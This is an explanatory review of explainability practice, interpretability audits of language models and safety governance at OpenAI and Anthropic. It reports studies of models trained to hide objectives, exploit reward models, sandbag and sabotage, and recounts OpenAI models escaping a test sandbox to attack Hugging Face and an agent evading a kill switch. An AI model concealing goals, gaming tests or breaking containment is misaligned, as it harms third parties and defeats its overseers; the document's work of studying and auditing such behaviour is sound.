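*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* found that responsible AI work has shifted from improvised to routine, and the same shift appears in explainability. In an early study by Hong and colleagues, practitioners experienced in explainable AI invented their own methods because their companies had no process for it. Since 2023, interviewees have more often described explicit company goals for explainability, internal audits of it, and, in healthcare and finance, instructions to design explanations with doctors or other experts. Designers and programme managers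 also do more of the work. In one study, user experience staff observed how people interacted with a language model and turned their observations into suggestions for the engineers.

Habiba and colleagues concluded that industry still lacked a standardised framework for explanations. This is compatible with the trend in the review, since companies can each have a settled routine without sharing one.

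Software researchers had already tried to describe what such a routine should contain. Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, derived six activities from 79 papers and discussed them with 19 practitioners:

1. Decide what the explanations are for.
2. Find out who needs them.
3. Find out what the system can explain.
4. Weigh explainability against other qualities.
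5. Design the explanations.
6. Evaluate them.

The practitioners also sketched a development process for an explainable self-driving car. They thought its activities would fit into the processes their companies already used, which suggests a company could add explainability without a new department. But this was an opinion about a hypothetical project, and the researchers did not follow any company that tried it.

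### Do the explanations help?

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly served the engineers who built the models rather than the people affected by them. The same year, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists put too much trust in interpretability tools. This is a particular danger for engineers who check models, because they may misread an explanation and stop looking for the fault.

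Later work suggests that both problems persist. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used an explanation method.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used methods, such as SHAP, that credit a prediction to its inputs | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
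| Tested the explanations in a study with users | 11.8% |
| Did not check that explanations matched the model, or assumed that they did | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |
| Found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

About three quarters of the respondents thought the explanations had helped, although nearly half did not know how to check them. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and they cite Kaur and colleagues' finding as a reason to be cautious about users' enthusiasm. The enthusiasm and the caution could both be partly justified, because an inaccurate explanation may still lead an engineer to a real bug by making her look more closely at the data.

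One likely reason for the slow progress is that practitioners have many methods and little guidance on which to choose. The survey respondents who attributed predictions to inputs used 16 different techniques between them. The researchers who ran the survey also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a study with users.

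None of these studies compares similar companies with and without a dedicated explainability team, so nobody knows whether such a team produces better explanations. A comparison would also face a selection effect, since a bank that must justify loan refusals to regulators has more reason both to hire specialists and to be careful.

Measuring the outcome would be easier. An auditor could take 200 refused loan applications from each bank, replace the facts the bank cited for the refusal with those of a typical successful applicant, and count how often the model changed its decision. If the decision changed in 90% of cases at one bank and 80% at another, 200 applications from each would usually be enough to show the difference. Banks that set up a team may already differ from those that don't, so the auditor could do the count both before and after some of the banks set one up.

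### Four teams and a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers have better evidence about their own work because they can plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) reported an experiment of this kind, which many later studies copied.

The reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training have biases, which the chatbot can learn to exploit instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this, and then trained it not to reveal its objective. Separate teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. The methods available to them included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, though access differed between teams.

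*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed.

Because only four teams took part, the losing team's lack of data might have mattered less than its members' skill. The experiment also can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams could search the data as well. But companies can control access to training data, so the result is relevant to how they organise their checkers. An outside evaluator who can only talk to a model is poorly placed to find a concealed objective, however independent she is. Someone inside the company may have the access she lacks but less freedom to publish the findings.

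Another drawback of human teams is that they can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and a further process combined their findings.

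The gain from combining the agents is smaller than it looks. If the attempts were independent, at least one in a group of four would succeed about 43% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

Anthropic used many attempts, so the findings probably often included the right answer without the combined system selecting it. Human auditors will likely have the same trouble picking the right answer from a tool's long list of suspected problems.

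Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning the game it used to test its agent. This is the most favourable result for interpretability in the later studies, but Anthropic also developed the agent on that game, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Do interpretability tools help auditors?

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by planting 14 behaviours in copies of an open model. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. They counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. They ran the agent 16 times on every model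 with each set of tools.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus special prompting methods that the agent had to operate itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus the same methods with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best methods did not need access to the model's internals. The interpretability tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. This is discouraging, because a company is most likely to want interpretability for a model that conceals something.

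Individual tools sometimes helped a lot. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks these into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One hidden behaviour was hostility to AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent spotted it in one of 16 attempts on one version of the model. It succeeded in eight with sparse autoencoders from Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI has since taken on as an outside assessor. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which helped the agent choose its questions. Three other tools did better still, with 14 or 15 successes each, and two of them used only the model's responses.

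The tool meant to increase honesty also made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. At other times the agent misread useful evidence. Once, features about the format of programming competitions suggested that a model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked it general questions about puzzles. A human specialist might have made the connection, which is an argument for employing one, but the study did not test this, and its agent used one of Anthropic's smaller models.

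Human auditors also did poorly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The team had to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on tests, and classified only one correctly at first and two after a second round. They found readings of the models' internals promising but hard to trust.

Planted behaviours may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Open models answered tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picked out odd responses and changed the prompts to find the cause.

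In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short piece of code, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for the code's random numbers. When an investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

These experiments gave the researchers questions with known answers. They showed a second AI model the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. A change counted as effective if it shifted the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was 15 points or less. Some predictor models saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe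 activations in ordinary language.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the predictors used the tools. The tools' output did affect the predictors, sometimes by supplying a useful fact and sometimes by misleading them. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. In cases where a change did affect the behaviour, the researchers found an explicit statement of the causal link in the ordinary-language descriptions only 0.6% of the time.

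Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast with planted behaviours. A planted secret tends to appear in the activations as an idea unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt itself, such as the parameter names, so it does not stand out.

The test used small target models. It also excluded tools that intervene in a model's calculations, because using them would have come close to running the experiment itself. An auditor who can change the prompt and see what happens does not need to predict it, and a full investigation cost only a dollar or two. The test's findings matter more for questions that changing a prompt cannot answer, because if the tools fail where researchers can check them, there is less reason to rely on them where nobody can.

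Supporters of interpretability sometimes reply that the tools are good for suggesting ideas, which an auditor can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In all four cases, another AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, but it came from a showcase of the tools. The result is also more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools on its own models and had no obvious reason to want this result.

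### Interpretability before a release

AI developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Karvonen and colleagues discuss the cards for two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). For both, Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions that were hard to answer with its other tests, such as whether the model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, whether it was thinking about how a grader would score it, and whether it had negative emotions that it did not express.

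A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass most behavioural checks, and reading its output would not reveal the problem. A reliable way to detect this from the model's internals would be very valuable, because it affects how far anyone can trust the rest of the testing. But nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so nobody can measure how often interpretability tools are wrong. Anthropic presented most of its examples with warnings about how far to trust them.

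For behavioural testing of the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic used an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once. This agent found several of the behaviours described in the system card. Anthropic says that its investigator agent, which had interpretability tools, also found notable behaviours in real models, but it credits the conversational agent with the findings in the Claude 4 assessment.

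Anthropic has tested part of its pre-release audit in a blind trial. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits read the most suspicious ones. He classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated tester's summary identified only one of the saboteurs because it missed the evidence against the other two among thousands of less serious oddities.

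This is fairly good evidence for having a skilled person in the process. It is not evidence for interpretability, since he worked from the models' behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. He wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, so a specialist with such a finding would still have to persuade the people who decide on deployment.

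It is unclear whether interpretability has changed a release decision. Karvonen and colleagues' discussion of the two system cards mentions no model that Anthropic delayed, restricted or retrained because of what the tools showed. But a system card might leave out a problem that a specialist had persuaded colleagues to fix earlier.

A developer could test whether interpretability findings influence release approvals by asking approvers to record their decision and their estimate of the main risks before and after seeing the findings. If the findings changed neither the decisions nor the estimates over ten or more releases, the developer might still fund the work as research, but it should not tell the public that the work is one of its safeguards.

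## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI had four teams specifically responsible for the effects of very capable AI. By February 2026 it had closed three of them. Journalists and the company disagree about whether the fourth, Preparedness, still exists. The team's job was to judge how dangerous each new model was, and in August 2026 a judgement of this kind delayed one of them.

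### Three teams that closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Safety researchers, like their colleagues, need computing power to train and run models when they test ideas. In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2 to simulate people supervising AI more intelligent than themselves. After this training, GPT-4 performed much better than GPT-2.

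Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Leike also said that the company was not keeping its pledge to use at least 20% of its computing resources for safety measures, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, reaffirmed the pledge that August.

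Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in mid-2023 and tripled its supply every year. The first promise would be worth 20 units, spread over four years. By mid-2025 the company would have 900 units, and the second promise would be worth 180 of them. But the second promise covers "safety measures", which include far more than research on superhuman AI. One example is monitoring models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A company could therefore keep the second promise while giving very little to the kind of research that Leike's team did.

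The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, wanting more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI divided his staff among other teams.

A month earlier Altman had made Joshua Achiam head of mission alignment, reporting directly to him. Achiam's team promoted the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, to staff and the public. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, reassigned its handful of members and made Achiam chief futurist. He has since left the company, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

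OpenAI closed each of these teams when its leader resigned or changed jobs. Preparedness also lost its first leader, Aleksander Madry, when OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024, but the team continued. This was probably because OpenAI's release procedure depended on the team's reports, while no procedure depended on the other teams.

### From a risk rating to a release

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned it the practical work of testing models, monitoring and forecasting their risks, and reporting regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. The team was also meant to collect recommendations from other teams, including Superalignment. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

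The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It applies only to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not cover a chatbot that flatters unhappy users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rated High can, for example, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out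 what safeguards would be adequate during development, so it promised to halt development of Critical models until it had.

A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, in order to estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as red teaming by outside experts.
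3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends a release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

| Who | Powers | Who can overrule them |
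|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Rates the model and makes recommendations | Chief executive |
| Chief executive or delegate | Makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and appoints the group's members and chair | Board |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports | Board |
| Board | Reverses a decision or orders a different one | Nobody in the company |

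The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The Safety Advisory Group has no stop authority. The chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it, and under the rules it cannot "filibuster". It also lacks managerial independence, because its members serve one-year terms that he can choose not to renew. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted the Shuttle programme to need a technical authority's consent before flying with a known fault, whereas OpenAI requires only that the chief executive has had the chance to hear the objection.

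OpenAI's main promise is not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no figure for this, so the chief executive decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI policy blog ailabwatch, calls the second version clearer than the first but objects that it never specifies how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

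Two other provisions loosen it further. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. The chief executive makes the final decision on changes to the rules, subject to the board.

The arrangement has some strengths. One person is clearly responsible for each decision, the company keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. These records matter because the board can reverse a decision only if it learns of the problem in time.

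### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the models were working on ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

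A release decision comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, which happened during the company's own testing. The usual protections can also interfere with testing, because testers want to know what a model could do without them. Testing dangerous abilities is therefore dangerous too, and it requires an especially secure environment. The framework's rules for High cyber models covered security and wide internal use, but they did not keep the agents contained.

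Two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another safety group investigated the attack as outsiders. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article takes the point about reliability from the investigators' own report.

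OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the next model, never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report the number of trials. If there were 100, zero attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra may also have recognised the decoys, since OpenAI designed the test with a publicly known incident in mind.

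In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work on biological and cyber risks, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

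OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) added this denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article based on the Financial Times report, and admitted that she should have asked the company for comment first. She also noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn its story.

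In both accounts, the work continues and a separate senior person leads each risk area. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, since only OpenAI's mentions a common manager. A few facts would settle most of the disagreement, such as whether the three groups share a budget and who now combines their findings for the Safety Advisory Group.

Combining the findings matters because the dangers interact. According to the framework, a model with strong hacking skills that can work for long periods on its own might evade the company's monitoring and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. A biologist in one group and a security specialist in another could each judge their own part acceptable and miss this. Jain can review both parts if she has the time and staff.

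Jain's place in the company is also unclear. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over from the departing head of safety. If Jain answers to that executive, safety staff and the researchers whose models they rate have the same boss. Before the Challenger disaster, the director of reliability at NASA's Marshall centre likewise reported to the man responsible for developing the hardware.

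The attack on Hugging Face came weeks before the reported change, so the new structure cannot have caused it. By either account a Preparedness team existed at the time, so having one was not enough to prevent the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the team's members had any say over the security of that test, or how many other incidents they had prevented, so the attack does not show that the team was useless. It is also unclear whether the attack prompted the reorganisation.

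### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI has held back a model, Astra, because of safety findings. The company announced the findings on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Models attack Hugging Face; OpenAI at once pauses some of its research runs |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |
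| 6 August | After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra |
| 18 August | It announces that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the new safeguards good enough for release |

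OpenAI is the main source for these events, but a White House official confirmed that the company had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

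The delay to Astra is the better evidence that the rating system works, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the danger and confirmed it only later. Columbia's managers had wanted proof of danger before acting.

The two-week pause in training is harder to interpret. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least two days before the finding about Astra, which suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted it. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the attack to strengthen its systems. Stopping work because something has gone wrong is sensible, but most companies would do so even without a safety team.

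OpenAI also paused less work than a strict reading of its rules might require. The framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued the Astra training and testing that met its new security requirements and paused the rest. It could fairly answer that these requirements were the missing safeguards and that it formally rated Astra Critical only on 1 September. But it was writing the requirements while work on Astra was paused until it could meet them, which is a poor time to decide how strict to be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework.

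When OpenAI judged Astra's protections sufficient, they were stronger than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. It complied with the rest, and OpenAI relied on other protections, such as automatic filters and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September do not include the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive followed it.

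One of the changes gave staff a power they did not have under the framework. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is close to stop authority, but it applies to an incident in progress rather than a launch.

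### Why David Robinson resigned

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic article, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

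Robinson's main objection is to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this guarantees some failures, which will get worse as models become more capable. He also believes that researchers are learning to make models powerful faster than they are learning to make them behave. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company is sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thinks necessary. He blames this on the extreme confidence of people who have always succeeded.

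He wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other industries, and new science before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he compared the redundancy in nuclear power and aviation, where no single failure should cause a disaster, with the much weaker protection around AI. Besides the Hugging Face case, he cited a more recent one in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. He thought perhaps he should have stayed to argue for change, but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

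OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and its closer monitoring of models during training.

The events of August support both Robinson's argument and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI held back Astra before anyone outside could misuse it. But it made its test environments much more secure only after its own models had attacked another company, which is the pattern Robinson describes. His argument is strongest where a single failure would be irreversible. In those cases, OpenAI's reply depends on its tests detecting the danger in advance.

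Robinson's criticism carries more weight than most because he had inside knowledge of the launches, but outsiders have few ways to check his description of OpenAI's culture. Departures are also ambiguous evidence, since people who disagree with a company are the most likely to leave. The number of departures is still a practical problem for OpenAI. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left a few months earlier, and it had recently dismissed three safety researchers, citing policy violations involving sensitive information.

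### Four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is someone from an outside organisation who gets staff-like access to a company in order to assess it. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would give such people "employee-like access", after its rival Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI had already tried a small version over the summer. In October the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the company was already expanding that monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

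On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may talk to |
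| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; the scope of a second study is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

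Assessors can see unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and other material that outside testers usually cannot. The training data could be especially valuable, as it was to the teams that looked for a planted objective.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In the summer pilot, the testers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo can publish information from employees, such as an engineer's remark that her team skipped a test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

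Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks talking to staff matters because it shows outsiders what they have missed. The Boeing review panel learned much of what it knew about retaliation by interviewing employees.

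Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this, given Altman's promise. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor. METR also has staff at Anthropic, on broader terms.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

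Goodfire is the least independent of the four in practice, since its findings go mainly to the people training the models. Thezvi compares its role to contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts towards its independence, but its work for OpenAI is still closer to engineering help than to assurance.

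As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's and METR's cover how models behave, and Transluce's covers the quality of tests. An assessor might report that a model is well behaved without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had objected to its release. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results influence release decisions.

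## Safety roles at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief executive may reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic gives one officer a share in the final decision, and Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps a small team make a biological weapon. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, puts a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer's duties are to:

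- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check that major contracts fit the policy
- oversee the policy's implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
- deal with reports of possible breaches
- interpret the policy and propose changes to it

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

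The policy gives the officer something close to stop authority, similar to that of NASA's technical authority. But it has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule about who appoints or dismisses the officer. An officer who could lose the job for saying no would have much less power than the text suggests.

The officer also combines duties that the US Navy divides among three offices: interpreting the rules, proposing changes to them, approving releases and hearing complaints about violations. Anthropic limits the problem by requiring board approval for changes to the rules. It also commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, though the review does not examine whether the decisions were good.

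The rules now give the officer fewer firm commitments to cite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

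Anthropic may still pause whenever it chooses. It also promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, an officer who wants to stop a model has to argue successfully that its benefits do not justify its risks.

### The board, the trust and the internal critics

Anthropic's board hears about most of these decisions after the chief executive and the officer have made them. They must promptly send the board the Risk Report, their decision and the internal criticism. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors.

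The board and the trust must approve a report themselves if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. A stricter rule makes sense here, since a company in a race could use that argument to justify almost anything. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

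The reports make what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, rests its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. This format lets critics challenge one claim at a time. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review is weak evidence because Claude is judging an argument about its own trustworthiness, but it might still catch an error.

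The human critics include an internal Stress-Testing Team. When Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted in April 2026, the team could see the passages cut from the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on the cuts.

The team has no vote on a release under the policy, but Anthropic's procedures require internal feedback to reach the board. Outsiders have also seen some of this feedback. An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

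Anthropic pays members of the public who find ways round the filters that stop Claude helping with biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as these hundreds of people combined. The company compared its automated system with the bounty programmes it ran between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal complete in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but few safety teams compare their work with anyone else's.

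### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must investigate, protect the person who reported it from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

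This design avoids one weakness at Boeing, where the manager who received a complaint sometimes had to investigate it. It could still share another weakness, because employees who doubt that a channel is anonymous will not use it. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it need not tell the public. A long public silence could mean that staff found nothing serious, that they reported nothing, or that the company kept the reports private.

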